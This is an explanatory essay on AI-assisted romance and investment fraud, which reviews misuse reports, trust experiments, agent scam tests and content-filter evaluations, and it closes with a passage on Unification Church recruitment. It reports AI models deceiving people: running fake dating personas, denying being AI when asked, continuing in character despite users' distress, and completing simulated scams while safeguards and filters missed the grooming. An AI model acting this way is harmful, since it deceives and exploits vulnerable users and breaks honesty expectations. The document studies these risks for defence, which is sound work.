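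In a more elaborate use, one network, probably in Cambodia, invited people to join a WhatsApp group in which half a dozen accounts were discussing investments. One account posed as the expert and the others as investors with varying confidence. An OpenAI investigator who had received one of the network's text messages saw the discussion. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. With translation software and a few spare accounts, scammers can show a newcomer what appears to be a group of people who agree with one another, which a lone fraudster can't easily do.

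OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that was probably based in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and its members also posed as police officers collecting fines. They often combined these schemes, for example by using a dating persona to introduce a fake investment in gold.

OpenAI calls the three stages of the pattern the "ping" (contacting the target), the "zing" (stirring up emotion) and the "sting" (extracting the money). This scheme is looser than hook, line and sinker because the emotion doesn't have to be love, which takes months to build. It can also be fear of arrest or excitement about a bonus that expires tonight, which take only hours. The scheme suits a network that switches between scams, but it doesn't show the long period of trust-building that makes romance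 fraud expensive to run.

The Poipet accounts also contained signs of forced labour. Users had ChatGPT create advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and work permits. They kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but ChatGPT seems to have helped the operation manage its workers as well as deceive its targets.

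OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI could not verify claims that some targets had lost thousands of dollars.

OpenAI can only report on what happens on its own service, so its records would miss an operation that ran entirely on a model downloaded to the scammers' own computers. Those records may therefore make scammers look more old-fashioned than they are. According to the 2025 report, people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them, but this figure also covers only OpenAI's service. Checking a suspicious text takes one question, whereas a single fraud may take hundreds, and neither count measures how much money people lost or saved.

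### Why people still do the talking

Gressel and colleagues had heard reports of models automating the hook, but none of a model carrying out the whole line stage or an entire fraud. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying a company for access to its models.

Taking the money presents a different obstacle. This stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of grooming, so the organisers trust only their most skilled people with it. These staff have to notice when a victim hesitates and respond at once. They also manage the fake platform, invent transactions and move the proceeds.

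The researchers nevertheless expect automation to spread. Models can hold many conversations in many languages, and running them doesn't require dormitories that police can raid. Government pressure on the compounds will make captive labour harder to use, while models keep getting cheaper. At one point the researchers call full automation inevitable, but they also expect people to keep handling the final stage. The second forecast seems better supported, since the insiders objected to automating that stage because of the risk, and cheaper models don't reduce that risk.

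In a separate week-long trial, Gressel's team tested whether a model could win a stranger's trust as well as the workers do.

### A dating service run by software

Anthropic uncovered a network of fake dating apps that went further than anything the insiders described. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a Chinese app studio used the company's model, Claude, to build more than 20 apps and to run the personas on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human.

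About three-quarters of the profiles an American user swiped through were Claude personas and the rest were real people, and the user had no way to tell them apart. The real people were gig workers, and the studio paid them for each message, video call or social media follow. They persuaded users that the service was genuine by doing what Claude could not, such as appearing live on camera. Their messages were also partly automated, since a smaller model offered them three replies and they tapped one.

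The studio made its money from conversations. Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and bought more with coins sold in the app. The studio only had to keep them typing, so it did not need the skilled closers that the compounds rely on to persuade people to send $10,000 to a stranger.

Claude's personas accounted for roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026. That averages about 500 messages for each of 4,700 personas, or 36 a day, and about 94 for each of 25,000 people, or fewer than seven a day. These averages are upper limits because Anthropic gives its counts of personas and people as minimums.

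One person could easily send thirty-six messages a day, but the software's advantage was that it could maintain thousands of such personas at once. If each worker sent one message a minute for 12 hours every day, it would take about 234 workers to write 2.36 million messages in two weeks. That is nearly as many as the 260 or so who handled contact and trust-building in the Myanmar division. If the total includes the users' own messages, it would take roughly half as many workers.

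At an average of seven messages a day, the typical user's relationship appears to have been shallow. Jean Booth and the man she knew as Donnie exchanged about 44 a day for nearly eight months. The average could include a few users as absorbed as she was and thousands who lost interest after an evening, but the published totals don't show how the messages were distributed. Anthropic also doesn't estimate how much users paid. The case is good evidence that a model can take over the conversations on a large scale, but it doesn't show that a model can do what Donnie did.

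The case is also evidence about safeguards, because Claude replied in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion or role-play product, and no single exchange showed that the user was paying for each message in the belief that a person was answering. In a few cases, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but still replied in character.

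Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and warns that they are not typical of misuse. One well-organised studio made the dating apps, but most scammers may still be pasting messages into a chat window.

### What an automated scam costs

The insiders' claim that trafficked labour was cheaper than AI dates from 2024 and 2025. In *Cheap Date?*, published in December, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) tested whether it is still true. They had AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as write, attempt a romance scam in a synthetic online environment. The safeguards of the leading commercial models held, and very small models couldn't manage the task. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, complied and were capable enough to carry out the scam. The researchers conclude that these models could cut the cost of a scam by more than 90 percent compared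 with human labour.

*Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), an EconoTimes report on the paper, describes a test environment that linked a dating site, a social network and webmail. Each of 19 models made ten attempts, and an attempt succeeded if the agent sent an email that asked for a bank transfer and included payment details. Only 21 of the 190 attempts (11 percent) succeeded, all of them by open models.

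Each successful attempt cost about $0.20 in model use, and the average attempt cost about $0.30. If that average covers all 190 attempts, the total was about $57, or less than $3 per success. At that price, an 89 percent failure rate hardly matters to a criminal, who can run the program again.

However, the researchers had programmed the simulated targets to comply. The experiment shows that some models can complete the steps of the fraud, and how much that costs, but not whether they would deceive a real person. Compliant targets also keep conversations short. A real target may ask questions for months, as Booth did, and every message adds to the cost.

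The saving also depends on which work the model takes over. In the Myanmar division, 87 percent of the staff did contact and trust-building. If everyone there cost the same and a model did all of that work for free, the wage bill would fall by 87 percent. Senior staff presumably cost more than captives, so the true saving would be smaller. A cut of over 90 percent would require software to also do some of the work that the insiders considered too risky to delegate.

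The finding about safeguards is also limited, because Francis and his colleagues used the same set-up for all the models and did not try to get round their restrictions. The commercial models therefore passed a fairly easy test. In the dating-app case, a commercial model wrote most of the messages.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) is another reason for doubt. It tested whether ten models would act as the seller in a marketplace scam that takes payment in advance. Grok refused all 120 of its conversations and Muse took part in only 65, but the other eight took part almost every time. Of the 1,200 simulated conversations, 737 ended in payment, including at least 133 in which the model had recognised the scam. For the nine models that took part, the share of those conversations that ended in payment ranged from 22 to 93 percent.

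These results may be less contradictory than they look. Most of the messages in a fraudulent online sale or dating-app flirtation could also appear in an honest one, whereas an agent that has to carry a romance scam through to a bank transfer is given much more of the plan. If this explains the difference, a commercial model's refusal to run the entire fraud offers limited protection, because a criminal can use it for the innocent-looking conversation and do the rest himself.

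### Whom it pays to pursue

Cheaper conversation would increase the profit on each victim and change who becomes a target. Herley (2012) explained why targets would change in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, long before language models could hold a conversation.

Suppose that a fraction *d* of the population is "viable", meaning that an attempt to defraud them would succeed. Each viable person yields a net gain *G*. An attempt on anyone else yields nothing and wastes its cost, *C*. If a scammer pursues everybody, his average return per person is *dG* − (1 − *d*)*C*. This is positive only when

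*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

If one person in 100 is viable, each success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. Otherwise, the scammer has to choose his targets. He can use the same formula to decide whether a particular person is worth pursuing, with *d* now standing for the chance that this person will pay.

The example below uses invented costs to show what happens when conversation becomes cheaper. The larger gain is close to the average loss in romance fraud complaints to the FBI for 2025.

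| Net gain if the target pays | Chance needed if a failed attempt costs $500 | Chance needed if it costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| $2,000 | 20% | 2.4% |

If pursuing a target costs $500, someone with $2,000 to lose is worth pursuing only if there is at least a one in four chance that she will pay. If it costs $50, a one in 40 chance is enough. The compounds now discard people who have little money or keep raising doubts, which gives those people some protection. At the lower cost, they become worth pursuing.

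Herley also considers a scammer who ranks people by how promising they look. Suppose his ranking places a viable person above a non-viable one 90 percent of the time. If his costs are so high that even the most promising 0.1 percent of the population isn't worth pursuing as a group, he maximises his profit by pursuing only about 0.19 percent of the viable victims. If the limit is the top 1 percent instead, he pursues about 5.2 percent of them. A tenfold fall in costs would move him roughly from the first case to the second, so he would pursue about 27 times as many viable victims without getting any better at identifying them.

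"Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" by Herley argues that an email about a Nigerian fortune helps the sender because most people find it ridiculous. Every reply commits him to a long correspondence, so he wants sceptics to ignore him from the start. If a program handles the correspondence, he has less reason to put them off. Opening messages should then become more plausible, and scammers should be more patient with people who hesitate. No one seems to have measured whether this has happened.

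The model does not limit how many victims an operation can handle. Herley counts an attack as successful only if the money reaches the criminal, which usually requires bank accounts in other people's names. A compound with ten times as many trusting victims would still have the same 40 people to take and launder their money. They might then concentrate on the richest victims, as they do now. The dating apps avoided this bottleneck by collecting many small payments automatically. This suggests that automated conversation may at first be more useful to frauds that take a little from many people than to those that take a person's life savings.

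### Models that pose as victims

Researchers can also use language models against scammers. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, San Diego describe a system they built, CHATTERBOX, in which a language model plays the victim. It has 37 invented personas with jobs, families, hobbies and computer-generated selfies. The system makes their social media accounts look active and waits for scammers to write first, while people monitor the conversations.

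One 28-day conversation began when a stranger on the social network Truth Social complimented "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer, on his posts. She said she was a Ukrainian beautician, a persona much like the beauty-industry one the survivor from Myawaddy had played. On the fifth day, after only a dozen messages, she suggested moving to another app. On WhatsApp she checked in every morning, and when Jason said he tried to be in bed by 23:00, she said she went to bed around 23:30. She then brought up Bitcoin, as if she had happened to read about it in a magazine, and offered to teach him. On day 12 she pressed him to install a trading app. When the researchers stopped cooperating, she wrote that she was very worried about him.

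Like Booth's messages, these records avoid the problem of hindsight. The researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as the persona's age or an excuse for not installing the app, and see how the scammer adapts. But they can't learn which tactics work on people, because the model playing each persona follows instructions to act lonely and trusting and has no money at risk.

In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if both sides used such agents. In their mathematical model, a scammer doesn't know whether he is talking to a real victim or a decoy. After each turn he sees a reassuring, ambiguous or suspicious signal and revises his estimate. If he mistakes a real victim for a decoy, he loses one payment, but if he trusts a decoy, he reveals the bank account he uses to collect money, and the defenders can report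 it.

Even when conversation is cheap enough for a scammer to talk to everyone, he therefore still has to screen people before giving them his account details. In the simulations, scamming became unprofitable once decoys made up a large enough share of apparent victims. In Herley's terms, the decoys lower the density of viable victims and increase the loss from each mistake. Satyam and colleagues also found that, under their baseline assumptions, defenders had the advantage when both sides improved at the same pace. The thresholds depend on values that nobody has measured when both sides are automated.

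For now, many of the scammers who talk to decoys are people. A decoy that occupies one of them for a month keeps him from real victims for some of that time, but if he is a captive worker, it may also make him miss his quota and be punished.

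## A week-long trial of a language model against human operators

Scam organisers need what Gressel and colleagues call exploitable trust, which is trust strong enough that the target will act on a request, not just enjoy the conversation. The team's interviews couldn't show whether a language model can earn this trust alone, since no insider had described a model running the whole trust-building stage. So in early 2025 the researchers had a model and some trained people each try to earn the trust of volunteers, who believed that both were human.

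### The design

The team recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university in India and affiliated networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 began the main trial. Ten of those withdrew, leaving 14 women and eight men for the analysis. They came from 12 countries, and most had a bachelor's or master's degree.

The volunteers thought they had joined a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, they each messaged two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each partner. Both partners wrote first and, according to Gressel and colleagues' instructions to participants, introduced themselves as part of the study team. The rules allowed only text, so participants never saw or heard either partner.

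The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training over two days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the other partner's messages. With female participants, it played a 31-year-old software engineer from Mumbai, and with male participants, a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi. The human partners used similar personas, also of the opposite sex to the participant, but all conversations had to stay platonic.

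Both partners followed a week-long plan that the researchers based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. The model's plan began with food, hobbies and childhood memories and became more personal. On the fourth day its persona claimed to be ill, which invited sympathy. Participants would soon have recognized an ordinary chatbot, because it answers instantly in long, flawless paragraphs and never writes first. The researchers therefore added software that made the model text more like a person. They have not released this software because scammers could use it.

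On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to download and try a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform because the researchers could not ethically take anyone's money. Participants then rated both partners in a survey, and the researchers revealed the deception, which an ethics board had approved. The team screened volunteers for distress beforehand, monitored the chats, and reported no harm.

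### Trust in the two partners

In the survey, participants rated their agreement with short sets of statements about each partner, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports an average overall score of 3.78 for the model and 3.31 for the human partners. Both averages were only mildly positive, falling between neutral and agreement.

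Every participant rated both partners, so the researchers could compare the two ratings person by person. The *p*-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if participants trusted both partners equally. The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between participants. The paper labels it *r*, but the reported values match its *p*-values only if they are *d*.

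| Scale | What the statements are about | Effect size | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether the partner would listen and not exploit hurt feelings | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | Feeling closer, more positive and less lonely | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Virtual trust | Trusting the partner online and sharing personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
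| Overall | The scales combined | 0.64 | 0.007 |

The model scored higher on every scale, but the differences in reliableness and virtual trust could more easily be due to chance. The true overall difference is probably between about 0.1 and 0.8 points, a range calculated from the published figures. The range is wide but does not include zero, so the overall result is fairly solid for such a small trial.

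The scale with the clearest difference is mostly about listening. Two of its three statements are about whether the partner would want to hear what the participant had to say. A chatbot is well suited to this because it doesn't get bored or have other commitments. One participant called the model's persona "a very good listener" who "made me feel heard and understood". The victims in Whitty's research described their grooming in much the same way.

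Believing that a partner would keep a promise seems more relevant to handing over money, and the model's advantage on that measure was less certain. But with only 22 people and two effects so close together, the trial can't establish that the model was better at seeming attentive than at seeming reliable.

Gressel and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted people in general. These scores were lower than those for either partner, and the researchers conclude that even the human partners had raised trust somewhat. But the general questions were about strangers, salespeople and whether most people are selfish. Someone can distrust salespeople and still trust a particular acquaintance from the first day. Only a survey about the partners early in the week could have shown whether trust in them grew.

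Participants sent between 70 and 80 percent of their messages to the model, more than twice as many as they sent to the human partner. They may have preferred its company, and one described it as "almost addictive". The model could also restart a conversation that had gone quiet, and people tend to answer messages they receive. The extra contact may explain some of the extra trust, which makes it harder to tell whether the model wrote better messages. A scam organiser would still benefit from the extra contact by using software.

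### How participants explained away their doubts

Some participants briefly wondered whether the model's persona was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. One woman found the persona's answers suspiciously kind and asked whether he was using AI to write them. The persona replied that he was typing between work projects, and she believed him. She came to picture a developer who worked from home, missed his parents and got bored, and she wrote afterwards that she couldn't believe her new friend wasn't real.

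The model also made mistakes that few people would make. It forgot a participant's name and introduced itself again to someone it had already met. Participants accepted a short apology for being forgetful, much as Jean Booth had accepted Donnie's explanation that someone had stolen his photographs. In both cases, the innocent explanation fit the person the listener already believed in.

The participants had better grounds for their belief than Booth did. A university had told them they would be talking to two people, whereas no university vouches for a stranger on a dating site. Because the researchers had given them this false premise before the model wrote anything, it was sensible to attribute a forgotten name to an absent-minded person rather than a machine.

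Only one participant worked out the truth without help, according to Greenberg. Yet when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, saying that participants looked back at oddities they had excused and saw them as signs of a machine. They compare this to fraud victims recognising the warning signs only afterwards.

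Hindsight bias may explain why the answer suddenly felt obvious, but participants were right too often to have been guessing. If they had guessed, about 11 would have been correct, and the chance of 20 or more is less than one in 10,000. They must have noticed real differences between the partners during the week, but they had no reason to ask which one was a machine. A target of romance fraud is in a harder position, because she usually has no human partner to compare with and nobody tells her that one of her correspondents is a program.

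### How many people installed the app

Forty-six percent of participants did what the model asked, and 18 percent did what the human partner asked. The sample was small, so the difference is between roughly ten people out of 22 and four out of 22. The paper calls the model's rate "significantly higher" but doesn't report a statistical test.

Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts like these, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.10. This means that if both partners were equally persuasive, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten, which isn't significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. However, the test assumes that the 44 requests went to 44 different people, but 22 people each received two.

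The proper test uses only the people who complied with one request and refused the other. Its result depends on how many people complied with both, which the researchers have not published. Ten people complied with one request and four with the other, so the number who complied with both could be anywhere from zero to four.

| Complied with both | Only with the model | Only with the person | *p* |
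|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The result is significant only if everyone who complied with the human partner's request also complied with the model's. That is possible, since some people tend to comply with requests, but nobody outside the team can check. *USENIX Security '26 Artifact Appendix* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the materials the team released for reproducing the work, leaves out the trial for ethical reasons. Withholding the chats and the software makes sense, but the number of people who complied with both requests would reveal nothing sensitive and would show whether the result is significant.

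The trial also doesn't show that trust led to compliance. Gressel and colleagues argue that participants acted on their greater trust in the model, which is what makes that trust exploitable. But they report trust scores and app installations only separately, so we can't tell whether the participants who trusted the model most were also the ones who installed its app. Some may have trusted the model and ignored the app, while others may have installed it out of curiosity.

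### Whether the comparison was fair

The human partner recommended a puzzle game, while the model recommended a productivity app that its persona had first mentioned two days earlier and claimed to have helped improve. Many people will try something a friend has worked on when they wouldn't bother with a game, so the difference in requests may explain some of the gap.

The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests would have made participants suspicious. That is a good reason to use two apps, but not to give the model the same one every time. The model could have recommended the game to half the participants and the productivity app to the other half, with the human partner doing the reverse. The researchers also said they were struck by how often the model succeeded, regardless of how the human partners did. This claim is more modest and easier to defend, although with 22 people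 the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 24 to 68 percent.

Even that rate is hard to interpret, because both partners had introduced themselves as members of a university study team. Participants may have installed the app to help the study, or because they assumed a university would not harm their phones. But the study's rules banned links, and the model's request included one, which may have discouraged some people.

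The human partners were beginners. Greenberg reports that the researchers described the human operator as an expert in romance scams, but the paper mentions only six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their partners lacked a real scammer's desperation and months of practice, and that a real operation would probably do better. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how the model compares with a new recruit, but it can't show that the model would outperform the workers in a compound, despite the title of Greenberg's article.

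The paper does not state the number of human partners. If two or three people handled all 22 participants, one dull conversationalist could have lowered the human average considerably. The statistical tests do not account for this because they treat each participant's ratings as independent of everyone else's.

Ten people withdrew from the main trial, nearly a third of those who started it. They cited a lack of time or interest, and those who lost interest may well have found their partners tedious. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, compliance would have been 31 percent for the model and 13 percent for the human partners. Real scams have similar losses because workers drop people who don't respond. But the trial's results describe only people who were willing to keep chatting for a week.

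The trial also did not test whether a model can win a stranger's attention, as the researchers point out, because participants had agreed to chat every day. A week was also too short to show whether a model can keep up a persona for months. The researchers reply that in a real operation, trust-building only has to go far enough for a senior colleague to take over. This stage lasted about a month for one victim in Whitty's research and more than a year for another.

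Installing a free app takes little effort and no money, and the researchers accept that their 46 percent figure does not predict how many people would lose money. They also argue that their educated participants were probably harder to fool than typical victims, so the danger to others may be greater. That is less certain, because Whitty's largest survey found that victims of romance fraud tended to be well educated, and a university had assured the participants that their partners were genuine.

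The strongest finding is that a model from early 2025 passed as a person for a week with nearly everyone who had been led to expect a person. It also seems to have won somewhat more emotional trust than novices did. The evidence that it was better at getting people to act is weak. The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its abstract, stating only that models "may match humans in building emotional trust".

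### Asking a model whether it is human

Developers generally expect their models to admit to being AI when someone asks. Gressel and colleagues tested whether asking would protect a suspicious target. They instructed three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to pose as the human persona from the trial. They asked each model five plain questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each in separate conversations. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

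A developer can't solve this simply by forbidding human personas. People use role-play and companion products knowing that they are talking to software, and a character who kept saying he was a program would spoil them. But when a user asks whether they are talking to a human, the model has to decide whether the question is sincere or part of the role-play, often with little to go on except instructions from the business that deployed it.

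The team told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about its findings in August 2025, and by July 2026 it had repeated the disclosure test on newer models. Greenberg reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted to being an AI, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did when the questioner called deceiving people with AI unethical and demanded the truth. When asked only whether it was an AI or a bot, ChatGPT admitted it less than half the time and Claude never did.

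Two of the three companies' models had therefore improved, but a correspondent's denial of being an AI is still poor evidence that they are human. ChatGPT still usually failed to admit to being an AI when simply asked, and Claude admitted it only under pressure that few people would apply to someone they were fond of. Booth apologised to Donnie for asking much milder questions.

Anthropic told Greenberg that the trial did not reflect its current safeguards. It said it had since introduced new fraud detection systems and a test, run before every launch, of how Claude handles romance scams. Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately throughout 97 percent of the simulated conversations, according to the company. The researchers replied that this figure probably applied to complete scams, including the request for an investment, whereas they had studied the much less conspicuous friendship that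 comes before it.

According to the safety report for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's policy experts generally build such tests by describing an imaginary user's character, aims and tactics. Another Claude model plays that user, and a rubric determines whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. If the romance-scam test follows this pattern, its user may be a scammer looking for help. In the trial and on the fake dating apps, the user was the person being deceived, so a model could handle the scammer's requests very well and still treat the victim badly. The report also notes that the model's remaining failures were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play, and a fraudulent persona can easily look like role-play.

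The dating apps show that this problem reached real users. 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news article on the case, reports that the studio required Claude never to admit to being a bot. The studio's software also marked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. This was in April 2026, about a year after the trial. By contrast, in *Cheap Date?*, where agents had to attempt the whole scam, the leading commercial models' safeguards held, as the researchers' argument would predict.

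### Why content filters missed the scam

Companies that build products on language models often add a content filter, a separate program that reads messages and flags harmful ones. Gressel and colleagues tested three: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They considered it unethical to send victims' real conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each dialogue covered seven days of first contact and trust-building and stopped before anyone asked for money. Three human experts reviewed 40 percent of the dialogues for realism.

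For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote 250 tax scams, 250 online-shopping scams and 250 ordinary chats. The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

| Dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

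Llama Guard 3 provides the most informative comparison. It caught nearly all the tax scams, which are short and full of threats and deadlines, but almost none of the romance-baiting. The other two filters mainly detect abusive or toxic language. They missed every tax scam as well, which shows that they are the wrong tools for fraud, so their results reveal little about romance-baiting in particular.

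The researchers classed all the romance-baiting flags as false positives, so by their count no filter correctly identified a single dialogue. OpenAI's filter, for example, had flagged an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. All these dialogues were part of a scam, but according to the artifact appendix, Gressel and colleagues had another language model judge whether the flagged content was actually harmful. Messages from the grooming stage are seldom harmful, so this scoring method made a result near zero very likely.

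Even if every flag counted, whatever the reason for it, the best filter, OpenAI's, would have caught only 18.8 percent of the romance-baiting dialogues. It flagged 0.4 percent of ordinary chats, but the difference may be due to length. Each romance-baiting dialogue ran to between 210 and 350 messages, which gives a filter that makes occasional mistakes many chances to make one.

All three filters checked for harmful content that the messages didn't contain. Reminding someone to eat lunch, asking about her childhood and saying you hope to meet her someday are harmless in themselves, and honest couples send the same messages. The harm lies in the purpose of the whole conversation, which a filter can't detect by checking one message at a time. A filter strict enough to flag the affection would also flag it between honest couples.

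Gressel and colleagues propose that filters examine whole conversations for a pattern, such as intimacy that grows quickly, followed by talk of money. This should help when one system can see both parts. But in the compounds, a senior worker takes over before the money comes up. If a model did the grooming and a person took over at that point, the model's provider would see only a warm friendship that stopped. The whole exchange passes through the messaging app, but the scammers choose encrypted apps, so the company that runs the app can't read it.

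A provider can also monitor activity across conversations, since one customer running thousands of affectionate personas is conspicuous even if each conversation is unobjectionable. This monitoring would work better against large operations like the dating apps than against a fraudster with a handful of targets, and it can't cover models that criminals run on their own computers.

The researchers also suggest that users test their correspondents with tasks that people find easier than language models do, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. These tests may stop working as models improve. They would also fail to detect AI used the way most of the insiders said they used it, because a worker who pastes in a model's replies can still solve the puzzles himself.

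## Recruitment to the Unification Church

Research on the Unification Church is unusual because it counts the people who went home without joining, while studies of romance fraud rarely count those who lost interest after a few messages. Sun Myung Moon founded the church in Seoul in 1954, and by the 1970s his young followers were a common sight on Western streets. According to *The Unification Church*, by the sociologist Eileen Barker (2018), they were disproportionately white, middle class and well educated. They spent long hours raising money and recruiting, and they married partners Moon chose, sometimes people they had met only hours before. The public called them Moonies, a name that members now find derogatory.

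### The seven conditions for conversion

The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark began observing the church's first American branch in early 1962, when it was still tiny. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) gives the group and everyone in it false names. *The Market for Martyrs* (Iannaccone, 2006) identifies the group as the Unification Church and its missionary, "Miss Lee", as Young Oon Kim, a former professor from Korea. Kim arrived in Oregon in 1959 and won five committed converts in two years. The group then moved to San Francisco, after two women left their husbands and children to join and the neighbours objected.

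By mid-1963 Lofland and Stark counted 21 converts. They also talked to people who had taken an interest and never joined, and they concluded that conversion required seven conditions. They pictured these as a funnel, since each condition reduces the number of people who might still convert. The person must:

1. have felt acute tension for a long time, usually over some frustrated ambition;
2. see problems in religious terms, and not mainly in psychiatric or political ones;
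3. have become a religious seeker, dissatisfied with ordinary churches;
4. meet the group at a turning point, such as a move, a failed exam or a lost job;
5. form a close bond with at least one member, or already have one;
6. have no close ties outside the group, or none that interfere;
7. spend time with committed members every day.

The first three conditions describe someone who has not yet met the group. Elmer, for example, had lasted one semester at each of two colleges, worked in a plywood factory and saw himself as a young Thomas Edison. Lofland and Stark did not think his troubles were extraordinary. Plenty of people with worse troubles get divorced, see a psychiatrist or put up with them. One former soldier alternated between the group's headquarters and a psychiatric ward because he couldn't decide which explanation of his problems to accept.

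Recruits usually formed a bond with a member before they believed. Kim recalled that she could not agree with the message intellectually when she first joined Moon's circle in Korea, but she felt so well among its members that she stayed. Lester, a graduate student, was still working through his objections weeks after he had turned his life over to Kim. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." The earliest American converts were three housewives who lived near one another, the husband of one of them, and his friend from work. According to Iannaccone, Kim's lectures and press releases brought in no one, and neither did the group's later radio spots and public meetings.

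Friends and relatives outside the group could pull a recruit away from it. One newly married student was drawn to Kim and Lester, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. He rushed in one night and announced in tears that he was leaving, though he still thought the message was probably true. It took him months to stop believing it. Most converts had nobody close enough to pull them back, often because they had recently moved or had fallen out with their families. A German immigrant was close to his mother but did not write to her about the group until months after he had accepted its teaching.

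Lofland and Stark had full information on only 15 converts. The model fits all of them, but the researchers had built it from those same people. Converts also described their earlier misery after the group had taught them to see their old lives as empty. Iannaccone, drawing partly on unpublished work with Stark, writes that most converts were not actively searching for religious answers, which contradicts the third condition. The conditions about personal ties have more support. Iannaccone reports that scores of later studies, of groups as different as the Hare Krishnas and the Mormons, found that conversion spreads through friendships and families.

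Lofland became wary of how widely others applied the model. In an encyclopedia entry on his work, Breschel notes that Lofland had meant it as an example of how to study one particular movement.

### Lofland's five steps

Lofland returned to the subject in *Becoming a World-Saver Revisited*, first published in 1977. By then the church in California had become far better at recruiting, and he divided its method into five steps: picking up, hooking, encapsulating, loving and committing. The 1965 model had mostly listed the conditions a recruit had to meet. The new steps described how members could deliberately produce the last three of those conditions by befriending a stranger, taking him away from everyone else he knew and keeping him in their company.

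Chris Edwards's experience follows these steps closely. The New York Review of Books retells it in a review of his memoir, *Crazy for God*. In the summer of 1975, Edwards had just graduated from Yale and his girlfriend had left him. A young man stopped him on a street in Berkeley and invited him to dinner with "the family" he lived with. At dinner everyone smiled at him, took a passionate interest in him and piled brownies on his plate. They drove him that night to their farm at Boonville, ninety miles north of San Francisco.

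He stayed for the weekend, signed up for another week and then signed a pledge to stay for three more. Barely six weeks after the dinner, he was a full-time member, selling flowers on the street for a charity that didn't exist.

Edwards left after seven months, when his parents had him kidnapped by a "deprogrammer", a man paid to talk him out of his beliefs. The deprogramming may well have affected how he remembered the farm. Barker (1986) reports in *Religious Movements*, a review of the research, that former members who had been deprogrammed condemned their groups considerably more than those who had left on their own.

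In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes the one weekend she spent at Camp K, another of the church's Californian camps, where she pretended to have wandered in by chance. She was studying deprogramming and expected to find brainwashing, so she was not a typical guest either. Her account is useful because she monitored her own reactions and recorded which techniques worked on her.

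### What each tactic did

Concealing the group's name kept newcomers from acting on its reputation. Edwards's hosts called themselves the Family and did not mention Moon for weeks, with good reason. Barker cites a late-1970s survey in which about a thousand Americans in their late twenties and thirties gave their opinion of 155 well-known people. Nearly all had heard of Moon, 1 percent admired him, and only the murderer Charles Manson rated lower. By the time Edwards learned that the church was Moon's, he already loved the people he had met there. In the early 1960s, members had hidden their purpose differently, by going to other groups' religious meetings and posing as fellow seekers.

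However, the church could also recruit people without hiding its identity. When Galanti walked into its San Francisco centre, the first thing anyone told her was that it was the Unification Church. There was a sign outside, and she signed a form that named the church. She had read about its earlier deceptions, and its new honesty made her less wary.

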